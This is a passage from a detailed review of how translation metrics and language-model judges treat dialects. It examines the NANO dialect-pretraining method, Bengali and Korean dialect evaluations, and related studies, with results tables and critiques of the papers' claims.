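| BLEU | 0.401 | 0.065 |

Sami and colleagues conclude that language-model judges outperform the older metrics. Their evidence is mostly Lin's coefficient, which favours the judges because they used the same 0 to 10 scale as the human raters. On ordinary correlation, chrF scored slightly higher than GPT-OSS and not much lower than Gemma, and with 125 ratings the gap between chrF and Gemma could easily be chance. Gemma was also rating its own translations. Sami and colleagues doubt that this helped it, since its scores were the closest to the blind human ratings, but a judge that favours its own translations could still agree well with people when most of those translations are good.

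The judges also penalised valid spelling differences, a fault that Aepli and colleagues had found in metrics. Despite instructions to ignore spelling differences that don't change the sound, they marked down a translation into the Noakhali dialect that used a different but equally valid spelling of the word for "one". The human rater gave it 10, Gemma 7 and GPT-OSS 6. Gemma's agreement with people also varied widely by dialect, from 0.729 for Mymensingh to 0.186 for Noakhali on Lin's coefficient, but each figure comes from only 25 translations. Cost limited this part of the study to open-weight models, so stronger judges might do better.

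The Bengali study measures accuracy, not whether a judge prefers standard text to dialect. Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) tested for such a preference more directly in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*. They had three language models rate 2,019 tweets in African American Language and their standard English rewrites on 12 traits, such as intelligence, politeness and articulation. When shown one tweet at a time, the models generally gave the standard versions higher scores for good traits and lower scores for bad ones. Most of the effects were small or moderate, and articulation had one of the largest, at about 0.6 to 0.7.

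The gaps mostly grew when the models received both versions together. For DeepSeek-V3, the average effect size rose by about half. This matters because evaluation judges often choose between two answers placed side by side. But in other versions of LLaMA, showing the tweets together did not consistently widen the gap unless the prompt also named the dialects.

These 2,019 tweets also make up most of the human-written pairs that Mire and colleagues used. On those pairs, more reward models favoured African American Language than mainstream English, but the models and the task were different. A language model asked how articulate a tweet is may apply a stereotype that has no consistent effect on a reward model's overall score. *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (2026) also found that nine of ten language models associated African American English with more negative traits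 when they considered the speaker as a neighbour, and all ten did so for a roommate. These results are evidence of a consistent prejudice against speakers of the dialect, but they don't show that the same models would mark down a correct translation or answer.

Comparisons between whole languages give another reason to doubt a uniform penalty. *Fairness or Fluency* (2026) cites several earlier studies in which judges gave lower scores to text in languages with little training data. *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (2026) found nearly the opposite with eight judges and reward models. The judges scored identical content highest in Hindi and Hebrew and near the bottom in Italian, French and Spanish, a gap of 0.4 to 0.5 points on a five-point scale. The reward models scored English lowest. Languages differ far more than dialects do, so the result may not apply to dialects, but it shows that a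 scorer does not always favour the variety most common in its training data.

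## How does NANO work, and how much of the improvement is due to it?

Sun and colleagues thought a metric might treat dialects more fairly if its network first learned to recognise them, and they built NANO to test this. NANO is an extra stage of training between the general training that teaches a network many languages and the fine-tuning on human ratings that turns the network into a metric. The name refers to the "no?" or "na?" that speakers of Indian English add to the end of a sentence.

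### From web sentences to a metric

The team worked in five steps:

1. They split mC4, a large multilingual collection of web pages, into sentences.
2. They labelled each sentence with a language and a country. A language identification program supplied the language and the web address supplied the country, so an English sentence from a site ending in ".in" counts as Indian English, or en-IN. For Mandarin, the program could also guess the regional variety, and the team discarded sentences where its guess disagreed with the address.
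3. They paired each sentence with a tag, which was true half the time and false half the time. Some tags name a variety, such as en-IN, and others only a language, such as en-any. The standard version of NANO balances the two kinds equally.
4. They trained mT5, a multilingual network from Google, to output 1 for a true tag and 0 for a false one.
5. They fine-tuned the network on human ratings from the WMT translation contests of 2015 to 2019, and kept the 2020 ratings for testing.

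A training line looks like this (the sentence is invented):

`candidate: the children are playing outside, no? language: en-IN`

The target is 1 if the sentence came from an Indian site. With the tag en-any the target is also 1, and with de-any, for German, it is 0. mT5 normally writes text, so the team used the raw value behind its first output token as a numerical prediction and trained the model to bring that number closer to the target. During fine-tuning, the line also contains a reference, the tag is always a general one such as en-any, and the target is a human rating.

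NANO ran for 200,000 steps of 128 examples each, which took about a day on 64 of Google's TPU chips. The full fine-tuning run took three days for the XL size of mT5 and nine for XXL, so NANO adds relatively little training time. NANO trains mT5 on a new task but with little new text, because mT5 had already trained on mC4.

### What the labels can teach

NANO covers ten languages and 95 varieties, but not Portuguese, because Portuguese was not among the WMT languages. Any gain in Portuguese must therefore carry over from other languages.

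A "variety" here is a language combined with a country. English has 27, including those of Norfolk Island and the Pitcairn Islands but not those of Nigeria or Singapore. Japanese and Pashto have one each. Country codes also miss every dialect that doesn't follow a national border, such as African American English, and Sun and colleagues list this among the paper's limitations.

Web addresses are weak evidence even for national varieties. In *FineWeb-CLaR*, Al Ghussin, Gavaller and colleagues (2026) used addresses to assign regions to 30.9 billion web documents, but succeeded for only 25.61%. In samples of the labels based on weaker clues, mostly country endings such as ".in", 17.1% matched the region given in the page's code and 37.8% matched the server's country. Neither check shows which dialect the author writes in, and the paper warns against treating such labels as the author's location.

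Even a correct label may carry little information about dialect. Many sentences on Indian sites would also be normal in British English, yet NANO may still train the network to reject the tag en-GB for them. The 2022 version of the paper described the task as judging whether a sentence is acceptable in a dialect. The 2023 version more accurately describes it as judging whether the sentence comes from text identified as that dialect.

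The false tags may also be too easy to reject. Sun and colleagues don't specify how they chose them. If they chose false variety tags uniformly at random from the whole list, only 26 of the 94 wrong tags for an Indian English sentence would name another variety of English. The network could reject the other 68 by recognising the language alone.

### NANO compared with the same network without it

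The fair comparison is between each NANO model and a fine-tuning-only model, the same network trained on the same ratings without NANO. The three mT5 sizes have about 0.6, 3.7 and 13 billion parameters. The table gives the dialect version's success rate against the altered sentence, without NANO and then with it.

| | Base | XL | XXL |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.50 → 0.50 | 0.55 → 0.54 | 0.57 → 0.57 |
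| Portuguese | 0.39 → 0.44 | 0.57 → 0.65 | 0.82 → 0.81 |
| Mandarin | 0.46 → 0.45 | 0.51 → 0.59 | 0.74 → 0.74 |

NANO clearly helped at XL, where it added about 110 successes in Portuguese and 100 in Mandarin, but the gain disappeared at XXL. The XL gains are too large to be explained by the choice of test sentences, though the paper reports no repeat training runs to show how much the results vary by chance.

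Model size made a much bigger difference than NANO. Without NANO, moving from XL to XXL raised the success rate by 0.25 in Portuguese and 0.23 in Mandarin, about three times the gain from adding NANO to the XL model. Sun and colleagues call NANO "size-efficient", and it does improve a smaller model without making it larger, but the XL model with NANO still scores well below the XXL model without it. In Mandarin, XL with NANO only matches BLEURT-20's success rate of 0.59.

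No model beat chance significantly in English. The XXL models came closest, with 65 or 66 of the 71 wins they needed.

NANO looks better on average scores. At XXL, it increased the dialect version's average lead over the altered sentence from 0.15 to 0.19 in English, from 0.12 to 0.15 in Portuguese and from 0.11 to 0.13 in Mandarin. Sun and colleagues suspect that a few large increases raised the average without changing which version scored higher. They state that the average lead with NANO is positive for all models and languages, but at base size it is −0.01 in Portuguese and zero in Mandarin.

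The scores for the faithful machine translation show how much of the larger lead comes from a smaller dialect penalty and how much from a harsher penalty for changed meaning. For Portuguese:

| | Cost of changing the meaning | Gap between the machine translation and the other dialect | Dialect version's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| XL, fine-tuning only | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| XL with NANO | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
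| XXL, fine-tuning only | 0.14 | 0.02 | 0.12 |
| XXL with NANO | 0.17 | 0.02 | 0.15 |

At XXL, the whole gain comes from a harsher penalty for changed meaning, and the gap that might reflect dialect stays the same. At XL, the harsher penalty accounts for about two thirds of the gain. These differences are small, the numbers are rounded, and the scales may differ between models. Still, there is little evidence here that NANO made the metric much more tolerant of dialect.

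The same problem appears when the metric compares a human translation in the other dialect with a faithful machine translation. The XXL model with NANO scores the human translation higher in only 35% of Portuguese examples and 38% of Mandarin ones, compared with 32% and 38% without NANO. At XL, NANO raised the rate from 21% to 25% for Portuguese and from 31% to 35% for Mandarin. Some of the remaining gap may be due to the translators' freedom of wording.

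### Agreement with human ratings

A metric could also become more robust to dialect by getting worse at measuring quality, so Sun and colleagues checked how well the models agreed with the 2020 WMT ratings. They used a variant of Kendall's tau, a correlation based on how pairs of translations rank, and averaged it over translation from English into seven languages.

At XXL, agreement with people barely changed, from 58.6 without NANO to 58.3 with it. At XL, the paper reports a rise from 49.2 to 54.2, but 49.2 appears to be a mistake, because the seven scores listed for the fine-tuning-only XL model average 53.0. On that basis, the gain is about 1.2 points instead of 5, and the XL model with NANO still scores slightly below BLEURT-20's 55.2. These results support the 2023 abstract's claim that NANO preserves agreement with people, but give only modest support to the 2022 claim that NANO improves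 it.

### Do the dialect labels cause the gain?

Sun and colleagues also trained versions of NANO with different languages and tags. The results raise doubts about their hypothesis that the improvement comes from explicit dialect information.

| Training before fine-tuning | Portuguese | Mandarin |
|---|---|---|
| XL, none | 0.57 | 0.51 |
| XL, Mandarin and Portuguese | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| XL, Mandarin, Portuguese and some English | 0.64 | 0.57 |
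| XL, all ten WMT languages | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| XXL, none | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| XXL, dialect and language tags in balance | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| XXL, more dialect tags | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| XXL, language tags only | 0.82 | 0.76 |

At the XL model size, training on Portuguese dialect labels helped Portuguese less than training on ten other languages. The Mandarin and Portuguese labels were the cleanest, because the team had checked them against the identification program. In 2022, Sun and colleagues described the larger sets as increasingly noisy, yet those sets worked better. Training on a wide range of languages seems to matter more than having accurate labels for the dialects in the test.

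At XXL, the language-only version, which was trained without dialect tags, did as well as the standard version in Portuguese and Mandarin, or slightly better. Sun and colleagues call this surprising. They still prefer to keep the dialect tags, since a model without them can't learn to give higher scores to text in a requested dialect. In English the language-only version did worse, with 0.53 against 0.57, but the difference is only four or five sentences.

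This comparison would be more informative at XL. NANO had no effect on the success rate at XXL, so there was no gain to explain, and the XXL results differ too little to rank the versions. The paper concludes that a balance of tags beats a higher share of dialect tags, but those two versions had almost the same results, which don't clearly support that conclusion. Training an XL model only on language tags would show whether the dialect labels contributed anything at that size.

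Another useful control would be an XL model trained on the same sentences without tags. Continued pretraining (further training on text before a model learns its final task) can improve dialect robustness without labels, as it did for Aepli and colleagues' Swiss German metric.

*Different Perturbations, Different Mechanisms* (Srivastava and Chiang, 2026) went further and, by design, used no dialect text for training. Srivastava and Chiang continued training the language model Llama-2-7B on the German, Italian and Arabic parts of mC4, which are mostly standard language. They then trained simple classifiers on standard text and tested them on dialects. Continued training on the unmodified text raised the average dialect score in eight of nine tasks and left the ninth unchanged. Adding random typos raised all nine scores and gave the best result in six.

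Some of NANO's gain at XL could likewise come from extra training in general. This explanation is weaker for mT5, which had already been trained on mC4, than for Llama 2, whose original training was mostly in English. Srivastava and Chiang also tested a different task, classification rather than scoring translations.

### Why a stronger model may gain less

Later work on Québec French shows a pattern similar to NANO's at XL and XXL. Khan, Khoury and Kosseim (2026), in *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?*, continued training nine language models on 30 million tokens of Québec text each, then tested whether they could match regional expressions to their meanings. With formal text, the model that gained most rose from 27.5 to 35.7. Gains shrank as the starting score rose, and the two strongest models lost 1.4 and 2.2 points. A strong model's earlier training may already cover most of what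 a small dialect corpus could add. However, Khan and colleagues caution that their training method, which makes only small changes to a model, may underestimate what large models could gain.

The choice of training text also affected the results. Informal text, mostly from web forums, lowered the score on Québec expressions in eight of the nine models. In the model that gained most, removing the literary texts eliminated nearly all the gain. NANO uses whatever sentences appear on a country's websites, so its training text may contain few of the expressions that distinguish a dialect.

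Real dialect text doesn't guarantee better results either. Painter, Srirag and colleagues (2026), in *DiaLLM*, continued training three models on about 20 million tokens from 18 regional varieties of English. Before any fine-tuning, all three scored 4 to 11 points lower than they originally had on a benchmark of standard English tasks rewritten in African American English. Their scores on the standard version fell even more, which suggests a general loss of ability rather than a problem with dialect alone. After fine-tuning on ordinary instructions, one model rose well above its original dialect score, one returned to about the same level and one stayed below it.

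There is also evidence that regional labels carry useful information. *MAPLE* (2026) pretrained models with metadata about where text came from, and these models predicted unseen text from each continent better than models without metadata. But better prediction doesn't necessarily mean better understanding, since the Québec French run that predicted Québec text best had one of the lowest scores on regional expressions.

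### Scoring without a reference

Sun and colleagues also fine-tuned their models for quality estimation, where the metric sees the English source instead of a reference. Here NANO raised the XL model's success rate from 0.67 to 0.76 in Portuguese and from 0.67 to 0.75 in Mandarin. At XXL it again made almost no difference, with every rate at 0.84 or 0.85.

When the models' input included both the source and a reference, NANO hardly helped at any size. The XL model went from 0.63 to 0.64 in Portuguese and stayed at 0.55 in Mandarin, while the XXL model fell from 0.79 to 0.75 in Mandarin. The appendix reports a clear improvement for this setting, but the success rates and human agreement scores in its tables are identical to those for scoring without a reference. They are probably copies, so they aren't separate evidence of an improvement.

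If the other numbers in the mislabelled table also come from scoring without a reference, the XXL model with NANO scored the human translation in the other dialect higher than the machine translation in 67% of Portuguese examples and 75% of Mandarin ones. With a reference and no source, the rates were 35% and 38%. That would mean much of the remaining penalty comes from comparing the wording with a reference, which NANO does not change.

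### Can the metric reward the requested dialect?

Dialect labels have a clearer purpose in dialect awareness, where the user requests a particular dialect. Sun and colleagues tested dialect awareness on Mandarin by scoring mainland and Taiwanese translations against a machine translation, using either a mainland or a Taiwanese tag.

Their test does not match their definition. They kept the text fixed and checked whether the right tag gave it a higher score than the wrong tag. The definition keeps the tag fixed and compares two texts, as a user who has requested one dialect would. The paper's average scores allow the right comparison:

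| Requested dialect | Text | XL, fine-tuning only | XL with NANO | XXL, fine-tuning only | XXL with NANO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwanese | Taiwanese | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Taiwanese | Mainland | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.77 |
| Mainland | Mainland | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.81 |
| Mainland | Taiwanese | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.77 | 0.78 |

The conclusion about NANO stays the same. The XL model with NANO passes for both dialects, and the XXL model passes only for mainland Mandarin. These results are averages, but the definition requires the right order for every pair.

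The fine-tuning-only models provide a baseline for judging the effect of dialect tags, because they were not trained on them. Changing the tag still changed the XXL model's score for the same text by up to 0.04. With NANO, the XXL model's score changed by no more than that. The tag had a much larger effect only on the XL model with NANO, which scored mainland text 0.14 higher with the right tag than with the wrong one.

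In Portuguese, which NANO had not covered, all four models scored the Brazilian text higher even when the tag requested European Portuguese.

### Measuring dialect separately in Korean

A more recent approach scores dialect separately. Park, Yu and Kim (2025), in *Steering LLMs toward Korean Local Speech*, wanted language models to translate standard Korean into the dialects of Jeolla, Gyeongsang and Jeju. Their system, DIA-REFINE, passes each translation to a dialect classifier. If the classifier detects the wrong dialect, the system names that dialect in a new prompt and has the model try again, for up to three attempts in total. In one version, the model generates several candidates per attempt, and the classifier picks the one most likely to be in the right dialect.

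Park and colleagues use two scores. The target dialect ratio is the share of outputs that the classifier assigns to the requested dialect. The dialect fidelity score, DFS, compares the output h with a dialect reference r and the standard source s:

DFS = log [(1 + cos(h, r)) / (1 + cos(h, s))]

Here cos measures the similarity of two sentences inside a network trained to recognise Korean dialects. The formula leaves out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. A positive score means the output is closer to the dialect reference than to the standard sentence.

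Their main example is a sentence about Jeju having few special medicinal herbs:

| Output | BLEU | chrF++ | DFS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost a copy of the standard sentence | 52.54 | 67.82 | −0.672 |
| Several dialect forms | 27.78 | 36.80 | +0.672 |

The lexical metrics score the copy higher because the Jeju reference shares most of its words with standard Korean. DFS scores the second output higher, but as Park and colleagues acknowledge, the dialect forms in that output are not from Jeju. In this case, DFS gave a higher score to text that differed from standard Korean, even though the dialect was wrong.

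Across five language models given example translations, adding the version with several candidates raised the average target dialect ratio from 0.33 to 0.62. However, the classifier that computes this ratio also selected the outputs and provided the feedback, so some of the gain may come from outputs that suit the classifier more than they would suit a speaker of the dialect.

*Metric-Construction Coupling Inflates Measured Synthetic Dialect Recovery* (Han, 2026) shows how much such an overlap can matter in a related setting. Han trained models on Korean dialect text made by rules, then counted typical dialect words in their output. When the rules could produce the words being counted, a model achieved 91.8% of the gain from training on real dialect. When they could not, this fell to 8.1%, although measures that did not use the word list stayed about the same. Painter and colleagues found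 a similar problem when they rewarded models for dialect features that a classifier detected. The training method that optimized this reward most aggressively did not produce the text people judged most dialectal.

Park and colleagues did not evaluate whether the translations kept their meaning, and no native speakers rated them. The target dialect ratio rose from 0.33 to 0.62, but average BLEU fell from 54 to 45. That drop may come partly from BLEU's usual penalty for dialect words and partly from real translation errors.
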